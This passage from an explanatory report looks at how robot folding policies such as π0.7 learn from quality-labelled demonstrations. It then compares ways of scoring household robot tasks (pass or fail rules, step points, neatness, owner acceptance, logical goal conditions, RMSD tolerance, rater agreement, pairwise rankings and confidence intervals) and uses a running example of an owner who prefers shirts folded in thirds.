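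The model can also receive subgoal images, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image model generates them from the current camera views and the next instruction. Ai and colleagues explain that some details are hard to put into words, such as "the particular appearance of a cleanly folded t-shirt". A picture can show where the fold line should be and which way the collar should face.

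Subgoal images improved shirt folding on a larger robot for which the team had no laundry recordings. With these images, π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert human operators, who had never folded a shirt with that robot either, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

### Results with and without the labels

Ai and colleagues trained a version of π0.7 without the three labels and tested it on making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. It did worse than the full model on every task, especially in successes per hour. A version that kept the labels but left out the earlier models' rollouts also did worse. The rollouts varied widely in quality, and the team concludes that the model needed both the rollouts and the labels describing them.

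A second experiment tested this on T-shirts and shorts. The team ranked human demonstrations by speed and fold quality, then trained eight models from scratch, one with labels and one without on each of the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the demonstrations. With labels, performance improved with each larger set, even though the average quality of the demonstrations fell. Without labels, adding the weaker demonstrations could make the model worse.

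This is a better test of whether to discard flawed demonstrations than Hugging Face's, because it varied the amount of data and the labels separately. But it provides less evidence about different folding methods. Two flawless recordings of equal length, one of folding in halves and one of folding in thirds, would receive the same three labels. The success rule did not distinguish the two methods either, since it required only a compact, neatly aligned fold placed properly on the pile.

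Subgoal images could show the difference, but the image model generates them from the robot's instruction. If the instruction is just "fold the shirt", the image will show a fold that is likely under the model, which may not be the one the owner wants.

### Do quality labels help smaller teams?

*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested quality labels like π0.7's on 5,000 simulated demonstrations, about 35 hours. A computer scored each demonstration by how steadily it progressed. The team pretrained models on the same recordings in four ways: unchanged, with labels, with the worse half removed, and with more weight on the better parts. It then fine-tuned each model on 24 other tabletop tasks.

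| Model | Success without labels | Success with labels |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% |

When the team repeated the training from different random starting points, labels helped in six of nine comparisons, made no difference in one and hurt in two. For X-VLA, removing the worse half of the data worked better than labels in all four settings tested. On a real robot, labels raised the success rate only from 31.7% to 32.5%. A small company should not expect labels to help as much as they helped Physical Intelligence. However, these tests did not involve cloth, and they used an automatic progress score, which is cruder than a person's judgement.

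### How far the two results conflict

Hugging Face and Physical Intelligence agree that mixing good and bad recordings without labels can hurt a policy. They disagree about the remedy, and Hugging Face did not test labels. Its reward weighting determines which movements training favours, but the policy never receives that information as an input, so an owner cannot use it to request a different fold.

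The amount of data probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Hugging Face had 131 hours of folding, while Physical Intelligence had already trained π0.7's predecessor on tens of thousands of hours from many tasks. With that much data, even an uncommon method may have enough examples to learn from. Chew Chia and colleagues found something consistent with this: their policy used all four kinds of action once it had 100,000 examples. But their task was artificial, so we can't use it to estimate how many examples of shirt folding would be enough.

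A small team that needs one reliable fold should probably follow Hugging Face's advice and agree on a method before recording. Chen and colleagues also used one method for the FoldNet++ robot, whose simulated demonstrations all follow the same sequence of folds, drags and a flip. A company that wants to offer several folds has to keep examples of each, and it should record which method each operator used. Adding that label during recording takes little effort, and the company can still train on a single method later.

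### An experiment that could decide

To settle the question, researchers would need to train on the same demonstrations with and without labels for the folding method. Suppose operators who are equally good at both methods record 1,000 folds in halves and 1,000 in thirds, starting from similar positions. Researchers could then train three policies:

| Training data | What the policy would show |
|---|---|
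| All 2,000 folds, with the method labelled | Whether the robot can learn both folds and produce the one requested |
| The same 2,000 folds, without labels | How much unexplained variety hurts |
| Only the 1,000 folds in halves | How well the robot does without the other method |

If the labelled policy folds in halves better than the policy that saw only halves, the folds in thirds have helped, perhaps by giving it more practice at spreading out shirts. If it does worse, mixing methods hurts even when the folds are labelled. Repeating the test with 100 and 10,000 folds per method would show whether the result depends on the amount of data.

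The researchers would have to measure how often the robot folds neatly and how often it produces the requested fold. They would also need more than the 20 rollouts per policy that Hugging Face used. Reliably distinguishing an 80% success rate from a 90% one takes about 200 rollouts per policy, so the difference between Hugging Face's 75% and 90% could easily be due to chance.

In a simulated test by Hong and colleagues, a robot kept its control over styles only when the new demonstrations had labels. The test is a partial precedent because it involved neither cloth nor a policy trained on a single style.

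Researchers could run an easier version with Hugging Face's public recordings. Demonstrations in the full set average about 83 seconds, so one person watching at four times normal speed could label every grip and spreading technique in about 33 hours. Researchers would also have to label the quality of each demonstration, because otherwise a method used mostly by beginners would look worse than it is.

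## How to score a robot when several results are acceptable

Researchers need a rule for judging each rollout to measure how often a robot folds neatly or produces the fold someone asked for. The choice of rule matters because the same rollout can fail completely under one rule and succeed completely under another.

### One shirt, four scores

Suppose a robot folds one of Ana's gym shirts. Its left gripper misses the hem twice before grabbing it. The robot then makes every fold and, after 215 seconds, puts the shirt on the pile slightly wrinkled, with one edge sticking out. Ana puts the shirt in her drawer.

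| Measure | Rule | Result | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | The shirt is folded and on the pile within 200 seconds | Fail | 0% |
| Points per step | One point for each of five steps, or half a point for a clumsy one | 4.5 out of 5 | 90% |
| Neatness | A rater scores the finished bundle from 0 to 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Owner's acceptance | Ana leaves the shirt as it is | Accepted | 100% |

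A pass-or-fail score shows whether the rollout met every clause of a written rule. It is easy to count, but here the rollout fails because it took 15 extra seconds, and the robot gets no credit for what it did well.

Points per step measure how far the robot got with one particular method. Shi and colleagues gave a full point if the left arm grasped the left side of a pair of shorts on the first attempt, and half a point if it needed several. A robot that used its arms the other way round could fold the shorts equally well but lose points. The KTH team's step score, described earlier, gives full marks even to a wrinkled shirt.

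Neatness scores usually don't measure how the robot reached the result. Liu and colleagues, for example, score neatness only by the finished garment's shape, compactness, flatness, stability and edge alignment. They also combine neatness, success and speed into a single number, which requires deciding how much weight to give each.

Acceptance measures whether the result suits one person on one occasion, so a robot can fail it despite getting full marks on the other three measures. This would happen if the robot folded Ana's best shirt in halves, perfectly and in 60 seconds, because Ana wants thirds and would refold it.

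Developers still need the other measures. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a humanoid robot try to fold a towel with five different policies, 25 times each. No attempt succeeded, but the policies' average progress ranged from 2.4% to 24.8%. That difference helps a developer decide which policy to improve, though none of them would give an owner a folded towel.

### Goals as logical conditions

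In simulation, a computer usually scores the result, so researchers have to write the goal in a form it can check. *BEHAVIOR* (2021), a benchmark of everyday household activities, defines goals as logical conditions on objects. In its example of packing lunches, the hamburger, the apple and the water must be inside a basket, and the basket must be on the countertop. The apple can lie anywhere in the basket. Crowdsourcing workers wrote such goals with a visual editor, which converted them into a formal language called BDDL. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024), a larger version of the benchmark, notes that several physical states can satisfy this kind of goal.

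A condition for a table for two could look like this (an illustration, not one of the benchmark's own goals):

$$\text{for 2 pairs } (p, f):\quad \text{onTop}(p, \text{table}) \wedge \text{onTop}(f, \text{table}) \wedge \text{nextTo}(f, p)$$

Here $p$ is a plate, $f$ is a fork and $\wedge$ means "and". Similar lines would cover the knives and glasses. The condition pairs each plate with its own fork. If it only required every plate to have a fork next to it, a single fork lying between the two plates would be enough.

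This condition accepts forks on either side of the plates, and diners who face each other or share a corner. Whoever writes it can extend it to cover one household's rules, using "or" to allow alternatives, such as a napkin on the plate or next to it, and excluding results such as a knife standing in a glass. For an owner who cares which side the fork is on, the writer could replace "next to" with "left of", if the language has that relation.

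A condition on the final state, written as relations between objects, will fail an acceptable result that its author didn't think of, such as a napkin folded inside the glass. It will also pass an upside-down plate unless a clause forbids it. Each relation is either true or false, so someone has to decide how far a fork can be from a plate and still count as next to it. The condition can't express the order of the steps or how gently the robot put the plates down, and no simple relation covers whether the plates and glasses look good together.

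Some benchmarks allow much less variety. In the table-setting task of *Habitat 2.0* (2021), the robot takes a bowl from a drawer and a piece of fruit from the fridge, and must put each at its own target position. A bowl placed at another seat would miss its target, even if the person eating from it didn't mind.

### How far a table can differ from the preferred one

In the DegustaBot study, Newman and colleagues instead asked people to set a table and then measured how much change those people would tolerate. After a practice round, each of 199 people in the United States set five tables on a screen, for a total of 995. They chose at least three objects from 125 pictures of tableware, then dragged and rotated them into place.

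After setting each table, the person rated their agreement with the statement "This is my preferred table arrangement" from 0 to 100. The software then randomly shifted and rotated the arrangement, and the person rated it again. The researchers counted the altered arrangement as acceptable if the rating fell by less than 0.2, which presumably means 20 points out of 100.

To measure how far apart two arrangements are, they used the root mean squared deviation (RMSD) after alignment:

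$$\text{RMSD} = \min_{R,\,g} \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left\lVert a_n - R(b_n - g) \right\rVert^2}$$

Here $a_n$ is the position of object $n$ in the preferred arrangement, and $b_n$ is its position in the other arrangement. The shift $g$ and rotation $R$ move the other arrangement as a whole to fit the preferred one as closely as possible. RMSD is the typical distance that then remains between matching objects.

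Suppose a fork, a plate and a knife lie in a row. If all three move 10 cm to the right, the RMSD is zero, because the alignment shifts them back. If only the fork moves, 3 cm further from the plate, the best alignment leaves errors of 2, 1 and 1 cm, and the RMSD is $\sqrt{(4+1+1)/3}$, or about 1.4 cm.

Alignment avoids penalising a good place setting for being slightly off centre, but it can also miss serious mistakes. If the robot swaps the fork and the knife in this example, turning the row by 180 degrees puts both back where they belong, so the RMSD is again zero. If the setting also had a glass above the knife, the swap would give an RMSD above zero. The study describes the random change as a shift and rotation of the scene, but moving everything together would also give an RMSD of zero, so the software presumably moved the objects separately.

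| RMSD | People likely to accept the table | DegustaBot's tables within this distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.05 | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| 0.10 | 19.9% | 53.2% |

DegustaBot's positions run from 0 to 1 across the image. If the RMSD uses the same scale and the image shows a metre of table, an RMSD of 0.01 is about a centimetre. More than a quarter of people would then reject a change that small. Some of those rejections may be noise, since people often rate the same thing differently the second time. People may also be stricter about a table they have just arranged than about one already set for dinner.

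Newman and colleagues conclude that DegustaBot produces tables people would likely accept between 14.5% and 53.2% of the time. The upper figure is generous because it includes tables at distances where only about one person in five would be satisfied.

The system also had to choose the tableware. The team showed GPT-4o, a vision-language model, pictures of a person's earlier tables and asked it to set a new one.

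| Earlier tables shown | Exact object chosen | Average RMSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 0.174 |
| 2 | 9.0% | 0.116 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 0.108 |

There were 25 objects of each type, so someone who knew that a plate was needed and picked one at random would be right 4% of the time. Without examples, the model did no better than that. Two examples improved both its choice of objects and where it placed them, but another two added little. Requiring the exact object is a harsh test, since a person who chose one white plate might be happy with another. The acceptance ratings can't show whether they would be, because the altered tables kept the person's own tableware.

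The team compared three models from 2024 on simulated preferences, and GPT-4o did best. These models are old, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do. The acceptance ratings will stay useful for longer, because researchers can use them to judge tables set by a newer model. Researchers could collect similar ratings for folding by showing Ana shirts whose fold line is off by one, three or five centimetres and asking which she would refold.

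### What folding tests accept

Folding tests also differ in how much variety they allow. In *Learning to Fold Real Garments with One Arm*, Hoque, Shivakumar and colleagues (2022) compared each folded T-shirt with a single template. They mention an earlier benchmark by Garcia-Camacho and colleagues (2020) that proposed tasks for two-armed cloth handling but did not evaluate learning algorithms.

Hoque and colleagues scored each fold by dividing the area shared by the shirt and the template by the total area they cover. Suppose the template is a shirt folded in thirds, 20 cm wide, and the robot folds it perfectly in halves, 30 cm wide and equally long. The score is 20/30, or 0.67. A person who controlled the robot remotely and aimed for the right template averaged 0.74, so the perfect fold in halves would score lower than that person's imperfect folds did on average. The team also applied a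 wrinkle penalty like the one in the *G.O.G* study. The person's folds had a slightly lower penalty than the goal image (0.088 against 0.093), so the software was probably counting ordinary garment edges as wrinkles.

The LeHome Challenge 2026 tested two-armed robots on folding long- and short-sleeved tops, trousers and shorts. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes the system that won the simulation round against 61 other teams, with a success rate of 79.6%. A garment counted as folded if certain marked points, such as those on the two sleeves, ended up close enough together and others stayed far enough apart. Tops had to meet five such conditions, and trousers and shorts had to meet four, with no partial credit.

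A neat fold that kept the sleeves apart would therefore fail, even if the garment's owner preferred it. Turning the bundle over doesn't change the distances between its points, so the score is the same whether the collar faces up or down. A robot could score 100% and still leave the collar facing the wrong way for an owner who cares about it. Scoring was more flexible in the final, which used real robots. A jury scored the results, and robots got points for partial success, such as folding one sleeve.

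*ClothDojo* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) doesn't use a template, because folding has several valid outcomes. In its simulation, the robot has to produce a compact, flat, rectangular bundle with little material sticking out. Any proportions, creases and order of steps are allowed. The score, $Q$, combines five measurements: how much the garment's area has shrunk, how flat it is, how rectangular its top surface is, how much its layers overlap and how close it lies to the table. The robot succeeds if $Q$ stays at or above 0.142 for three seconds.

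A shirt can pass whether it is folded in halves or thirds, with either side facing up. A rolled T-shirt might fail because it is less flat, and a broad bundle meant for a shelf might lose too many points for its area. The team chose the weights in $Q$ by comparing successful folds with unfinished ones, so $Q$ measures whether a garment looks finished and was not fitted to people's preferences. It classified 85.4% of cases correctly when finished and unfinished folds counted equally. The threshold is lenient, since successful human demonstrations averaged 1.037.

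*UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026) takes a similar approach with a real robot that folds trousers. The result has to be regular and stable, but it doesn't have to match one exact pose.

Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *iFlyBot-VLA Technical Report*, divided the folding of T-shirts and shorts into steps and reported how often the robot completed each one within a three-minute limit for the whole task. The results for each step show developers where the robot gets stuck. But a robot that folded the clothes equally well using different steps could lose points, unless the evaluators agreed to count those steps as equivalent. The time limit also affects the score. Without it, the robot completed the task almost 90% of the time, because it could keep looking for the right corners and flattening the cloth.

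ClothDojo's rule is the closest of the three to what most households would accept, but none of them measures whether the robot produced the fold a particular owner wanted. To measure that, Huang and colleagues' score would need an extra clause for each owner, like the collar-up rule in Physical Intelligence's test.

### How far raters agree

Human raters can recognise an acceptable fold that nobody thought to include in a rule, but they may disagree. Researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores due to real differences between rollouts. It is 1 if the raters agree perfectly. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored robot rollouts from 1 to 10. The correlation was 0.88 for a single expert and 0.99 for the average of all ten.

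*BOT-Scale* (2026) had eight people rate 800 videos of simulated tabletop tasks from 1 to 5, and found a correlation of 0.82 for single raters. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of $k$ raters will be if a single rater's reliability is $r$:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.82$, reliability is 0.90 for two raters, 0.93 for three and 0.97 for eight. A ninth would add only 0.003. For most folding tests, three raters are probably a reasonable compromise between cost and reliability.

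These figures may be too optimistic for folding. The robot failed in 37% of the BOT-Scale videos, and people easily agree that a failure is worse than a success. They would probably agree less about 800 shirts that were all fairly well folded. *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025) is closer to this case, because two engineers sorted only successful rollouts into high, medium and low quality. Their agreement was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. But they worked from written definitions of each level, such as whether the robot dropped the object, so they mainly agreed on how to apply a shared standard.

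Agreement between raters also doesn't show that an owner would agree with them. Three raters using the same guidelines could all score a fold in halves 5 out of 5, and Ana would still refold it.

### Comparing policies in pairs

Judging two policies against each other avoids some of these problems. A strict rater and a lenient one may give the same shirt a 2 and a 4 and still agree that it is better than another shirt. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared seven policies this way. Each evaluator chose a task and a scene, then ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, without knowing which was which. They gave each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, said which they preferred and explained why.

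The evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved faster or more confidently. Pairwise comparison can therefore capture preferences about how a robot does a task that a progress score misses. It also lets each site use its own objects and furniture, since the setup only has to match within each pair of rollouts.

Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies using 612 pairwise comparisons. To check the result, they ran all seven policies on every task, 4,284 rollouts in total, and ranked them by average progress. The pairwise ranking was closer to this full ranking than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the pairwise method, because its rankings came from the same tasks as the full ranking, while the conventional test used its own.

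RoboColosseum extended this approach to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the sites into random halves and ranked the policies separately in each. On two of the robots, the halves agreed on the order of about 85% of policy pairs. On the third, a cheap single arm, they agreed on only 59%, when chance would give 50%. So even many comparisons don't guarantee a stable ranking. The main ranking also uses each policy's successes and failures, not the evaluators' preferences, so it wouldn't show which policy people liked better when both succeeded.

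A ranking can't show whether the best policy is good enough, since an owner might still redo the better of two folds. Like pooled ratings, a ranking can also hide differences in taste. A laundry-robot company could reduce both problems by having owners compare the policies in their own homes, asking after each fold whether they would redo it, and reporting results separately for owners who want different folds.

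### What 18 successes in 20 rollouts show

Suppose Ana accepts 18 of the 20 shirts a robot folds for her. The observed rate is 90%, but the robot's long-run rate could be quite different. The simplest 95% confidence interval is 90% plus or minus 13 points, which runs from 77% to an impossible 103%. The Wilson interval, which Nguyen and colleagues use for success rates, avoids this problem:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

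With $\hat{p} = 0.9$, $n = 20$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%. If Ana's household washed 20 shirts a week, she would refold six of them at the lower end and fewer than one at the upper end. With 180 successes in 200 rollouts, the interval narrows to between 85% and 93%.

Even 100 trials are too few to resolve small differences between policies. In *LeHome*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four policies on folding a simulated garment, with 100 trials each. The best succeeded 70% of the time, clearly more than the next two at 45% and 44%. Those two could easily swap places if the team repeated the test.

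The interval also covers only chance variation among similar trials. It doesn't account for differences between shirts if all 20 rollouts used the same one, or for differences between owners if Ana judged all 20. Having Ana judge more shirts wouldn't show whether Ben would be satisfied. To estimate how many owners would be satisfied, a company needs judgments from many owners, and a few shirts from each may be enough.

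### What a report of results should state

A claim such as "the robot folds T-shirts with 90% success" leaves out most of what a buyer needs to know. A useful report would answer four questions.

| Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Whose standard was it? | Ana's, which she wrote down before the test |
| Which alternatives counted as successes? | Thirds only, with the collar up and the sleeves inside or outside, in any time under five minutes |
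| Who judged? | Ana, without knowing which policy had folded each shirt |
| How many trials were there? | 20 rollouts with ten different T-shirts, of which she accepted 18 (95% interval: 70% to 97%) |

When the choice of rule is debatable, developers can report the results under more than one. Zhang and colleagues did this for a parcel-sorting task. Their strict rule required the robot to put every parcel down the right way up, while a more lenient one allowed up to two corrections. For folding, a company could report how many shirts were neat in any style and how many were in the style the owner had requested. If it also published a photograph of every finished bundle and a video of every rollout, Ben could work out how often the robot would have met his own standard.
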